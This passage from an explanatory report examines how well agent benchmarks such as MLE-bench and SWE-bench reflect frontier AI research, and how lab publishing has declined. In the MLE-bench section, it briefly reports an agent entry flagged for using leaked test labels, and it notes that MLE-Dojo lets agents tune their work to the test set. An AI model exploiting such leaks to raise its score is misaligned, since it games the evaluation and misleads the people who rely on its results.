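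1. **Configuration.** The programmer adds a setting for the number of key and value heads, with a default that leaves everyone else's experiments unchanged, and checks that it works with the other settings.
2. **Parallelism.** The programmer decides which GPU holds which heads, and what happens when there are fewer key heads than GPUs.
3. **Kernels.** Large runs use specialised attention kernels. Someone has to confirm that these support shared heads, or write a version that does.
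4. **Checkpoints.** The new matrices have different shapes. The code has to save and restore them correctly, including when a run resumes on a different number of GPUs, and it still has to load old models.
5. **Serving.** The team that runs finished models changes how its software stores keys and values. Other teams may have tools that read the old format without the programmer knowing. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers.
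6. **Tests and review.** With 32 key and value heads, the new code should give the same results as the old. The programmer writes a test for this, and colleagues review the change.
7. **Trial runs.** Engineers compare speed, memory use and loss at increasing sizes before they commit a large run to the new method.

The parallelism step shows how a small test can miss an error. If 8 GPUs share each layer, each GPU holds one key head and one value head. If 16 GPUs share it, there are more GPUs than key heads or value heads, so the code has to copy each head onto two GPUs. The copies serve different query heads, so they receive different updates during training. The code has to add these updates together to keep the copies identical.

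A programmer who forgot the addition would see no problem on one GPU or on eight. On sixteen GPUs, the copies would slowly drift apart while training continued without an error message. If the checkpoint stored only one copy of each head, the first visible sign might be a jump in the loss after a restart. A benchmark task with a single GPU could test whether an agent understands grouped-query attention, but not whether it would make this mistake.

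### Easier and harder for agents

Mature code can also make an agent's work easier. An agent can run the test suite after each change to see what broke, and look up an unfamiliar setting in the documentation. Research code often has neither, and it may not work to begin with.

*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents cope with the installation problem. Four agents had to install everything needed to run 44 research repositories with demanding hardware requirements, without changing the original source code. The installed software could then detect the GPU in 80–93% of cases, but the repository's own program ran on one GPU in only 42–49%. Where the code supported several GPUs, it ran on two of them in 34–38% of cases. For one repository, two agents each installed more than 11 gigabytes of software but still lacked a component that they needed to compile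 for the specific combination of library versions.

These repositories were unusually complex, and the agents ran on models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer agents may do better. The agents' failure to get the released code running also doesn't show that the code was faulty. An engineer at a company would rarely face this task, because colleagues already maintain a working installation.

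Errors that leave the program running are harder to notice. For *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 7,553 problems that users had reported on GitHub while trying to reproduce 1,149 machine learning papers. In each of the five groups of papers, 52–59% of the problems were what they call a silent wrong setup, where the code runs but the experiment is not configured correctly. They included only papers with at least one reported problem, so the figures don't measure how common problems are.

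Li and colleagues also asked agents to find the problems by reading the paper and code without running anything. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, found something related to at least one reported problem for 90% of the ICLR 2026 papers, but it identified only 25% of the individual problems exactly. An agent could catch some of the remaining errors by running a good test suite, but few research repositories have one.

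Some tasks in research code may therefore be harder than similar work at a company, which would make p smaller than q for that kind of work. For example, a routine fix is probably easier in a well-tested internal library. Changes such as the new attention variant are probably harder at a company, because most of the difficulty lies in steps that a single-file script doesn't need. Good tests also don't make mature code easy for everyone. In a 2025 trial, AI tools slowed down experienced developers working in large repositories they knew well.

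Benchmark builders also remove many of the worst repositories before an agent sees them. Salunkhe and colleagues note that most benchmarks for reproducing papers include only papers whose code is public and already runs. They deliberately included papers with missing code or weights in their own benchmark. Even when a paper's code, data and weights were all available from its authors, the best of four agents reproduced the chosen result for only 41% of papers, though the four included no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

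## What frontier developers stopped publishing after 2019

In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI published fairly full accounts of how it built its best language models. By 2023 it published almost nothing about how it trained its models, and Google was tightening its own rules on publishing research.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Its paper described the model's architecture and how the company had collected the training text from web pages linked on Reddit. OpenAI held back the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger versions, citing concern about "malicious applications of the technology". It then released the weights in stages, ending with the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. By then two researchers from Brown University had trained a replica from the published description, which contained most of what other engineers needed.

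The GPT-3 paper of May 2020 was more detailed, although OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access to the model. It gave the number of layers, batch size and learning rate for eight models, the mix of training data and the total compute, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. It also disclosed that a bug had left some benchmark text in the training data and that OpenAI could not afford to train the model again. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates the start of the industry's secrecy about training procedures to GPT-3, which seems about three years too early for OpenAI.

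The GPT-4 report of March 2023 left out the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". The report did state that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. This supports the idea that companies can learn a lot from small experiments, but the report did not explain how to set them up.

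OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been "wrong" to share its research so openly, because AI would become extremely powerful. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* quotes the interview and cites a Washington Post report that Google researchers could now publish only after the company had used their findings in its products. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that leading AI companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

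In April 2025 the Financial Times described stricter publication rules at Google DeepMind, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists. According to Ars Technica's summary, *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025), three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations competitors could exploit and results that made its Gemini models look bad. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

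These articles all draw on the same Financial Times report, so they don't corroborate one another. Still, the researcher's example shows how much a single decision not to publish could hide. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in a 2017 paper, and switching to it produced by far the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress.

### The Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tracked company disclosures since 2023. Their first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten companies on 100 indicators. A company earns a point for each fact it adequately discloses about its flagship model, such as the size of the training dataset. "Upstream" indicators cover the resources used to build the model, and the rest cover the model itself and its distribution and use.

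*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the index's third edition, published in December 2025. Two people scored each of 13 companies on every indicator, agreeing 89.4% of the time before they discussed their differences. Companies could then correct the record or disclose more. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented the third edition's results as current in October 2026.

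The table gives the scores of the five large companies that appear in all three editions. Most of the earlier scores come from adding up the changes that Wan and colleagues report. One passage in their paper gives 2025 scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but those don't match the changes.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
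| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

Changes in method explain part of this rise and fall. In 2024 companies began submitting their own reports, disclosing facts they had not published before. In 2025 the researchers made many indicators stricter and added new ones, leaving only nine of the 100 unchanged. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. The researchers compiled Anthropic's report themselves, which may have lowered its score. Meta and OpenAI submitted reports in both years, so a lack of participation does not explain why their scores fell.

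Individual items give better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training dataset in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process) but not in 2025, and it also stopped disclosing its training compute. OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider. Meta reported using 16,000 GPUs for its earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave only the GPU type and total hours. It also published no technical report for Llama 4. About half the companies described the stages of training and the objectives of each, fewer than in earlier editions.

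For research benchmarks, the upstream indicators matter most. The average company earned 9.2 of the 34 upstream points, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. Only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train its model. Wan and colleagues also found that companies disclosed the least about compute for the models believed to have used the most of it. The overall scores don't fully reflect these gaps, because a company earns as many points for publishing terms of use as for releasing its training code.

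Companies that withhold information give much the same reasons OpenAI gave in 2023. Anthropic replied for 27 indicators that the information was proprietary and kept private "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google argued that compute figures, combined with details of the architecture and data, could help competitors work out its approach and attackers find weaknesses.

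Two companies have disclosed how their development costs divide up, which is rare. IBM estimated that an eight-billion-parameter Granite model cost $10 million. Data processing took $4 million, and the search for good settings, the final pre-training run, and post-training and its experiments took $2 million each. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, spent $7–8 million on its model, including about $6 million on compute and $1.5 million on research and development. Both models are small compared with those of the leading companies, and the two firms may categorize their costs differently. But IBM's figures suggest that a paper about the final training run could leave out most of the work.

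### Counting company papers

Frontier companies still publish research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 3,578 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI between January 2020 and March 2025. After adjustment for shared authorship, OpenAI accounted for only 64 papers and Anthropic for 62. The number of papers fell somewhat across companies between 2023 and 2024, and particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. This drop came before the press reported DeepMind's new rules, though the rules may be older than the reports.

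Studies of industry as a whole also show its share of papers declining. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell through 2024. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), the percentage of industry-funded papers has fallen by 14% since 2020. Neither figure measures how much work companies withhold, because industry's share can shrink just because universities publish more.

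The content of the papers companies still publish may matter more than their number. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that companies' conference papers may now be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. This is speculative, but it would explain why these papers have recently documented their experiments better than academic ones. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti that large companies still published many papers but were less likely to reveal how their most advanced models worked.

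### Work that is not missing at random

If companies chose which projects to publish by lottery, their papers would be a small but fair sample of frontier AI work. A benchmark built from them would give an imprecise estimate, which more papers would improve. If a company published, say, half its work on evaluation and a tenth of its work on training, reweighting could correct for the difference, provided that the company chose by lottery within each kind. Statisticians call such data "missing at random" because, once they allow for what they can observe, the chance that an item is missing doesn't depend on the missing value.

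Data are missing not at random when the chance that they are missing depends on something unobserved, even after accounting for what is observed. This is likely true of frontier developers' unpublished research, because companies have most reason to withhold the methods that give them the greatest advantage.

| Value to the company | Completed | Published | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
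| Ordinary | 60 | 30 | 0.6 |
| High | 40 | 2 | 0.2 |

The agent would succeed at 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 44% of all 100 projects. On the 32 published ones, its expected success rate is (30 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2) / 32 = 57.5%. All the projects are the same kind of work, so matching the benchmark's mix of work to the company's would not reduce the 13.5-point error.

More generally, let s be the agent's success rate on a project and r the chance that the company publishes it. Write E for an average over all projects. The success rate on published work is E[rs] / E[r], so its error as an estimate of E[s] is

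E[rs] / E[r] − E[s] = (E[rs] − E[r] E[s]) / E[r] = Cov(r, s) / E[r].

The covariance, Cov(r, s), is positive if the company tends to publish the projects that the agent does well. In the example it is 0.0432, and dividing it by the average publication rate of 0.32 gives an error of 0.135. If the company published twice as many projects of each value, the covariance and the average rate would both double, so the error would stay the same. A recovery in the number of company papers therefore wouldn't necessarily make them more representative.

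An outsider who knew the value of each project and both publication rates could count every ordinary paper twice and every high-value paper 20 times. That would give the right answer on average, although two papers would account for nearly half the total weight. But outsiders know neither the values nor the rates. Without assumptions about the 68 unpublished projects, the agent's overall success rate could be anywhere from 18% to 86%.

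The evidence for this kind of selection comes from the companies' own explanations and from what DeepMind's researchers told the press. Nobody outside the companies has measured publication rates. The direction of the error is also uncertain, because some high-value methods may be small changes that an agent could easily make. If so, tasks drawn from published work would understate what agents can do. Delays are less serious than permanent secrecy, because a paper can still become a benchmark task after a six-month embargo, though by then the company may have moved on to other methods.

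### Logs and reports of large runs

A few developers have published much more about their training runs. In 2022 Meta released a logbook for OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3, in which its engineers recorded problems as they arose. They trained the model on 992 GPUs over about two months. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by Meta's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. When the loss shot up, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They also tried a simpler optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters), saw progress stall and switched back. Academic papers seldom include decisions like these, made partway through an expensive run.

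Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a much larger operation. Over 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, and attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours, or once per 51,000 hours of GPU time. This is close to the rate assumed in the earlier example of a company with 10,000 GPUs. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work. For most of the rest, engineers had built software that detected the fault and restarted the run.

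DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs without going back to an earlier checkpoint. The report explains how DeepSeek used low-precision arithmetic and overlapped calculation with communication between GPUs. It puts the cost of training at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial experiments. DeepSeek's report on its R1 reasoning model, published a month later, briefly describes two approaches that failed. In the 2025 index, DeepSeek met 44% of the compute indicators, well above most large companies, but only 20% of those on the properties of its training data.

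Developers can release a model's weights without releasing what others would need to make it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A few projects publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, releases the data, training code, logs and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. Members of Marin, a project led from Stanford, also do their research in public. They propose experiments as GitHub issues, often predicting the result, and keep the failures public. When the loss of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model kept spiking in 2025, they tried several remedies before changing the attention layers partway through the run.

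Benchmark builders could turn such records into tasks that papers rarely support. For example, they could give an agent Marin's logs and a checkpoint from just before a spike, and ask it to diagnose the problem. Running the model would take more hardware than most benchmarks provide, but the agent could do part of the work from the logs alone.

### Comparison with closed labs

These runs are much smaller than the largest ones at closed labs. Llama 3's largest model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model of 2025 took about 1.2 × 10^24, using the standard approximation of six FLOP per parameter per token. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, released the same year, which is 13 times the Llama 3 figure and roughly 400 times the OLMo 2 figure.

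The published runs also differ too much to give a typical failure rate. OPT-175B's training restarted about once per 14,000 GPU-hours, more than three times as often as Llama 3's was interrupted. DeepSeek doesn't give a comparable count. The hardware, software and ways of counting all differ, so a closed lab's rate could easily lie outside this range.

Some of the engineering in Meta's reports probably carries over to closed labs. Many developers train on similar NVIDIA chips and have to split models, save checkpoints and replace faulty machines. Their employees also move between companies. Fortune (2026) cites data from Zeki showing that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta's reports are therefore probably a better guide to general practice at closed labs than to the methods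 that give one lab an edge. They are also becoming dated, since Meta published no such report for Llama 4.

Closed labs disclosed more about themselves in 2026, including figures on the share of their research done by AI agents. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the loss of the company's base models on a held-out sample of internal code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, but published them because he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He attributed a sharp improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, but did not describe the methods. The figures also do not capture advances made after pre-training.

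Outside evaluators may see more than the public does, but the companies influence what those evaluators can publish. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, which relays an October 2026 Reuters report, says that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports, while OpenAI usually removes confidential information. Both companies want to protect trade secrets, and they have especially strong reason to protect the training methods missing from public benchmarks.

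## Kaggle competitions as benchmark tasks from 2023

In a Kaggle competition, teams try to predict something from data, such as whether a satellite radar image shows a ship or an iceberg. The organiser publishes a description of the problem, a training set that includes the answers, a test set that doesn't, and the metric for scoring predictions. Teams upload predictions for the test set, often up to five times a day. While the competition runs, a public leaderboard ranks them on one part of the test set. A private leaderboard uses the rest for the final ranking, because teams that keep adjusting to their public scores can end up fitting quirks of the public part. The highest-ranked teams win bronze, silver or gold medals.

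A finished competition gives a benchmark builder instructions, data, a grader and the scores of up to several thousand human teams. The builder mainly has to add a budget. Competitions also share what *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) calls a common interface, so an agent that can read a description and write a file of predictions can enter almost any of them.

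### MLAgentBench and the making of MLE-bench

Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) described *MLAgentBench* as the first benchmark for agents that run machine learning experiments. Six of its 13 tasks came from Kaggle, two from introductory competitions and four from recent ones that the models might not have seen in training. The other tasks used standard datasets, open research problems and slow programs to speed up.

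An agent succeeded if it improved the metric by at least 10% over the starter code. How hard this was depended heavily on the starter code, since a program that starts at 95% accuracy can't improve by 10%. The best agent, which ran on Claude 3 Opus, had an average success rate of 37.5%. It succeeded in all eight attempts at predicting house prices, but in at most a quarter of attempts at the recent Kaggle competitions. The older tasks were easier as well as more familiar, so the difference doesn't show how much contamination contributed.

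In October 2024 OpenAI released *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a larger benchmark that compares agents with human competitors instead of starter code. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues started with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions and dropped Community Competitions, which Kaggle vets less rigorously, leaving 586. Machine learning engineers screened these by hand and chose 75, plus seven for developing agents. The 75 are 1.3% of the completed competitions and 13% of those screened by hand.

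To pass, a competition had to require skills relevant to modern machine learning, and its description had to be complete enough that competitors didn't need hints from the discussion forum. Its training and test data had to come from the same distribution, and the engineers had to be able to compute its metric locally from a table of predictions. The engineers excluded competitions that needed downloads from other websites, had restrictive licences or used data already popular outside Kaggle.

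The relevance rule brings the sample closer to frontier AI work. The other rules are mostly practical, but some remove difficulties that a company engineer would face, such as an incomplete task description or users whose requests differ from the training data. Chan and colleagues don't say how many competitions each rule removed, so it is hard to tell which had the largest effect.

The choice of competitions can change scores a great deal, even within Kaggle. Weco AI claimed that its agent, AIDE, beat more than half of human competitors on competitions the company chose. Chan and colleagues found that the best models available when Weco AI made that claim would beat the median competitor in only about 10% of MLE-bench competitions. They took this as evidence that the MLE-bench competitions were harder.

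Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a competition ends. In those cases, MLE-bench splits the public training data again, usually reserving 10% as a new test set. Some datasets are too small for this. The Vesuvius Challenge, which asks competitors to detect ink in ancient scrolls, has only three training samples, so MLE-bench moves one into the test set, leaving agents with one fewer to learn from than the human teams had. To check that the old and new test sets were comparable, MLE-bench scored Kaggle's example submissions on both and found similar results.

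An agent wins a medal if its score would have reached Kaggle's threshold on the private leaderboard. The thresholds depend on the number of teams:

| Number of teams | Lowest rank for gold | Lowest rank for silver | Lowest rank for bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Best tenth | Best fifth | Best two-fifths |
| 100 to 249 | 10th place | Best fifth | Best two-fifths |
| 250 to 999 | 10th place, plus one for every 500 teams | 50th place | 100th place |
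| 1,000 and over | 10th place, plus one for every 500 teams | Best twentieth | Best tenth |

The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. Each attempt lasts up to 24 hours on a machine with one A10 GPU, so a single pass through the benchmark can take 1,800 GPU-hours. The human teams often had weeks or months.

### One competition from prompt to medal

The iceberg competition, sponsored by the oil company Statoil, is one of MLE-bench's medium-difficulty tasks. The agent reads in its prompt that it is taking part in an offline version of Kaggle and has to train a model, run it on the test set and save the predictions. It may not label the test images by hand or look at other people's solutions. A separate file contains the competition's description. The agent can use a tool to check that its submission is in the right format, but the tool doesn't show the score.

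The original training set has 1,604 images, and MLE-bench reserves about 320 of them for testing. For each test image, the agent gives a probability p that it shows an iceberg. The metric is log loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where N is the number of images and y is 1 for an iceberg and 0 for a ship. Answering 0.5 every time gives a loss of 0.693. The gold threshold is 0.11374, which *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists as the score of the 16th of 3,330 teams. To reach it, an agent has to put a probability of about 89% on the right answer, taking a geometric average over the images.

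*ScienceFlow* (2026), by a team at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes how its agent worked on this problem for 24 hours. The agent first trained convolutional neural networks, a common type of network for images, and reached a loss of 0.110 on the validation data it used to compare models. When further work on these networks stopped helping, it returned to an earlier saved state and fed the networks' outputs into a model based on decision trees. It abandoned a later attempt to combine models, went back to another saved state and tried again. By the end, a combination of earlier networks had reached a validation loss of 0.0597.

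That validation loss is well below the gold threshold, but it is probably optimistic because the agent used the validation data to choose among many models. The grader computes the loss on the 320 or so test images and looks up where that loss would have ranked on the Kaggle leaderboard. A score matching about 333rd place earns bronze, 166th silver and 16th gold. ScienceFlow won a medal in all three runs.

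With so few test images, the medal colour depends partly on luck. If we assume that the losses on individual images have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their average is about 0.017. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 0.127 for its own agent in this competition, which missed gold by 0.013, less than that standard error.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

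OpenAI's o1-preview achieved the best result at launch, winning medals in 16.9% of competitions. It ran in AIDE, a scaffold (software that prompts a model and runs its code) designed for Kaggle competitions. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE but only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds, in which it often stopped early. The medal rate for o1-preview rose to 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each competition and needed a medal in only one. GPT-4o scored about as well without a GPU as with two.

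Scores have risen steeply since then. In April 2026 the leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository showed 77.8% for Disarray, an agent that combines four models, but marked it as having used leaked test labels. The best entries without that mark scored 61.3%. OpenAI lists known flaws in 11 of the 75 competitions, and in four of them the agent's files reveal information about the test answers. In one, about requests for free pizza, a data field reveals whether the request succeeded. The four leaks could add at most 5.3 percentage points, so they would not explain all of Disarray's lead. OpenAI postponed repairing the flaws until a planned second version to avoid invalidating existing scores.

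Praxist appears to have the highest score published by late 2026, with medals in 60 of the 75 competitions (80.0%), 49 of them gold. It runs several agents in parallel on each problem. Each agent commits to an approach before writing code, and the system then scores the results and decides which findings the next round of agents will build on. Praxist used DeepSeek-V4-Pro and ran up to eight experiments at a time for each competition, each on an H100, a much faster GPU than the A10. For every competition, Li and colleagues reported the highest officially graded attempt that passed their integrity check, so the result is more like o1-preview's eight-attempt score than its single-attempt score. They warn against comparing it with the public leaderboard. With the same grader and pool of hardware, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 won medals in 73.3% of competitions.

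ScienceFlow's 70.2%, an average over three full runs, is a better guide to what an agent can do when it must choose its final submission without seeing test scores. But the runs used up to two GPUs per competition, and the Huawei team estimates that the result would have been 63.6% with one.

Contamination could account for part of the rise, since Kaggle users post winning solutions publicly. Chan and colleagues found no sign of it in GPT-4o. The model did no better on competitions whose pages it seemed to know well, and rewriting the descriptions to hide their origin barely changed its medal rate (8.4% against 8.5%). Newer models may have seen more Kaggle material in training, and *AgentGA* (2026) cautions that any agent tested on Kaggle tasks may benefit from solutions its model has already seen.

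Medal counts are also a noisy way to compare agents. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that one agent won gold twice as often as another (11.8% against 5.9%) but had a mean percentile on the human leaderboards that was 10.4 points lower. A single task produced 17 of the 31 golds.

### MLE-Dojo and other extensions

Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 200 competitions for *MLE-Dojo*. They took 68 from MLE-bench and 74 from DSBench, a benchmark of data science tasks, then prepared 75 more and removed duplicates. They looked for moderately difficult tasks that many people had completed. They assigned 150 competitions to a training set for agents and 50 to an evaluation set.

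Instead of medals, MLE-Dojo uses a score based on rank. An agent in position p among N entries receives

s = 1 − p/N,

averaged over the public and private leaderboards. In a competition with 3,330 teams, moving from 334th to 333rd place turns no medal into a bronze but raises s by only 0.0003. An agent also gets credit for rising from the bottom of the ranking to the middle, which makes the score more useful for reinforcement learning. In the 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. It ranked ahead of 62% of human competitors on average in a set of easier MLE-bench competitions, and ahead of 38–43% in the other three groups of tasks.

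MLE-Dojo shows agents their score after every full submission. Qiang and colleagues limited each agent to 15 steps but did not separately limit submissions. An agent can therefore adjust its work to the test set, which MLE-bench tries to prevent. MLE-Dojo's evaluation set has only 50 tasks, so many of the 68 competitions from MLE-bench are probably in its training set. A model trained on them would have an unfair advantage on MLE-bench.

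Two other extensions address weaknesses of the Kaggle format. *DataMaster* (2026) keeps the model and training script fixed and lets the agent change only the data, for instance by cleaning it or selecting examples. MLRC-Bench uses research competitions from machine learning conferences, which are closer to open research, but it has only seven tasks.

### Competitions compared with lab work

A competition's organiser has already made many of the choices that Epoch AI's task list puts in the Decide and Design phases. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that AI research may have no clear problem statement and that working out which data and metric to use is part of the job. A medal is therefore mainly evidence of the ability to build and train a model once somebody has set the goal.

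Competitors also have little reason to care what happens to their solution after the competition. The final iceberg solution combined several models, all of which a company would have to maintain and run on every new image. On some leaderboards, tiny differences decide the ranking. In one competition with 1,152 teams, a gold medal required a score of 0.99823 on a metric whose maximum is 1, and OpenAI notes that very little separated the best team from the median. A company might reasonably prefer the median team's solution if it were simpler. The ranking would not show which solution was simpler, because Mignard and colleagues found almost no relationship between competition scores and general code quality.

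The subject matter also differs from that of industrial lab work. The 22 easiest tasks in MLE-bench form a smaller version called MLE-bench Lite. Ten of them involve images, six text, four tables and two audio recordings, and OpenAI categorizes none of them as training or fine-tuning language models. The full benchmark has two such categories, "Finetuning LLMs" and "Training LMs". In "Training LMs", o1-preview's medal rate was 33.3% with a standard error of 8 points, which implies about 35 attempts, or roughly two competitions at 16 attempts each. The number of competitions in "Finetuning LLMs" can't be estimated this way because no agent won a medal there.

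A few other tasks come close to frontier AI work. In the LMSYS Chatbot Arena competition, the agent predicts which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. Companies train reward models to make similar predictions during post-training. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 reached a log loss of 0.872, far better than the gold threshold of 0.984. However, the original competitors had older models and a different test set. Newer tools give agents an even larger advantage in competitions that date back to 2013.

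Chan and colleagues argue that the competitions still test "day-to-day skills that ML engineers use in frontier labs", including preparing large datasets, managing long training scripts and debugging models that perform poorly. OpenAI also reports MLE-bench results in its system cards alongside internal tests. Their argument is persuasive for some of this work, because companies change a training method, train a model and compare its loss on held-out data, as Pachocki's figures for OpenAI's base models illustrate. Improving a metric before a deadline is therefore part of frontier AI work, even if a Kaggle task is an easier version of it.

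Chan and colleagues add in their 2025 conference slides that a company can make many attempts and keep the best when the metric is automatic. This is practical for small experiments, such as searching for good learning rates on small models. Eight attempts at a Kaggle task take at most 192 GPU-hours, but few companies could afford eight attempts at a run that occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks.

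IBM spent twice as much on data processing as on searching for good settings for its small Granite model. In a Kaggle competition, the organiser does much of the data processing before the teams start.

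## GitHub issues and pull requests as benchmark tasks from 2023

Kaggle teams write their programs from scratch, but engineers at a company mostly change code that other people wrote. GitHub has a large public record of this work on existing code. It includes issues that users post and pull requests, in which programmers propose changes to the code. A project's maintainers review each pull request before merging or rejecting it. A merged pull request gives a benchmark builder a solution that experts accepted, often with tests that can grade other solutions.

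### From pull request to task

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and turned 2,294 of them into tasks. They chose popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and have clearer guidelines and more tests. The repositories include Django, for building websites, Matplotlib, for drawing charts, and SymPy, for algebra.

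These benchmarks split each pull request in two. The changes to test files become hidden tests, and the remaining changes become the reference patch. The agent receives the code as it was before the pull request, along with the text of the issue and any comments posted before work on the solution began.

One task comes from a SymPy function that solves equations such as x⁵ = 17² modulo 17, meaning both sides leave the same remainder when divided by 17. A user reported that the function missed the solution x = 0. The agent has to find this function in a codebase of several hundred thousand lines and add the missing case.

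The grader then runs two groups of hidden tests on the agent's version. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is applied, so they check whether the agent fixed the problem. Pass-to-pass tests check that the agent didn't break anything else. The agent's version has to pass every test in both groups. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

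| Stage | Pull requests left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from the 12 repositories | 93,139 | 100% |
| Merged, linked to an issue and including test changes | 11,407 | 12.2% |
| Installs, runs and turns a failing test into a passing one | 2,294 | 2.5% |
| Chosen for SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.5% |

OpenAI added the last stage in August 2024 with a 500-task subset, which *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents as more reliable than the original. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 software developers reviewed the tasks, with three checking each one for a clear description and fair tests. They reviewed 1,699 of the original 2,294 tasks, so part of the drop to 500 comes from tasks that nobody reviewed.

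### What the rules remove

Jimenez and colleagues adopted their rules so that a program could grade the tasks, but each rule also excludes some kinds of work. The right-hand column below is mostly inferred from how the rules operate.

| Rule | Work that drops out |
|---|---|
| The maintainers merged the pull request | Abandoned attempts and rejected changes |
| It resolves a linked GitHub issue | Work that people arranged in meetings, chats or mailing lists |
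| It changes a test file | Changes without tests, including many edits to configuration and build scripts |
| The code installs and its tests run | Code with outdated dependencies, and changes that need a cluster to test |
| At least one test goes from failing to passing | Refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, and most speed improvements |
| The tests don't use names that the solution introduced | Many new features |

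Together, the rules about merging, issues and test files removed 88% of the pull requests. The other rules removed 80% of what was left. Jimenez and colleagues had set up one software environment by hand for each release of a repository, and around half of the remaining candidates failed to install or run in it. Even some of the 500 Verified tasks do not run reliably, and Epoch AI leaves out 16 of them for reasons such as tests that need network access.

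Long refactors are especially hard to include. A team that moves a large codebase to a new internal design may spread the work over dozens of pull requests. Many of these would leave every test result unchanged, so SWE-bench would exclude them, and any that did qualify would appear as isolated fixes. *SWE Atlas*, from Scale Labs at the data company Scale AI, covers some of the missing work with separate tests of refactoring, test writing and codebase understanding. For the codebase understanding tests, engineers wrote 124 questions by hand instead of deriving them from pull requests.

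The rules also change each project's share of the benchmark. Django and Matplotlib each supplied 18% of the pull requests, but Django supplied 37% of the tasks and Matplotlib only 8%. A SWE-bench score therefore depends heavily on how well an agent can repair Django, a web framework.

Most of the surviving changes are small. The median reference patch is about 15 lines in a single function, though a few very large patches raise the average to 32.8 lines in 1.7 files. The repositories average 438,000 lines, so finding the right place to edit can be harder than writing the edit. This makes SWE-bench a better test of work in mature code than a Kaggle competition is, but it still covers only a small part of a change like the new attention variant described earlier.

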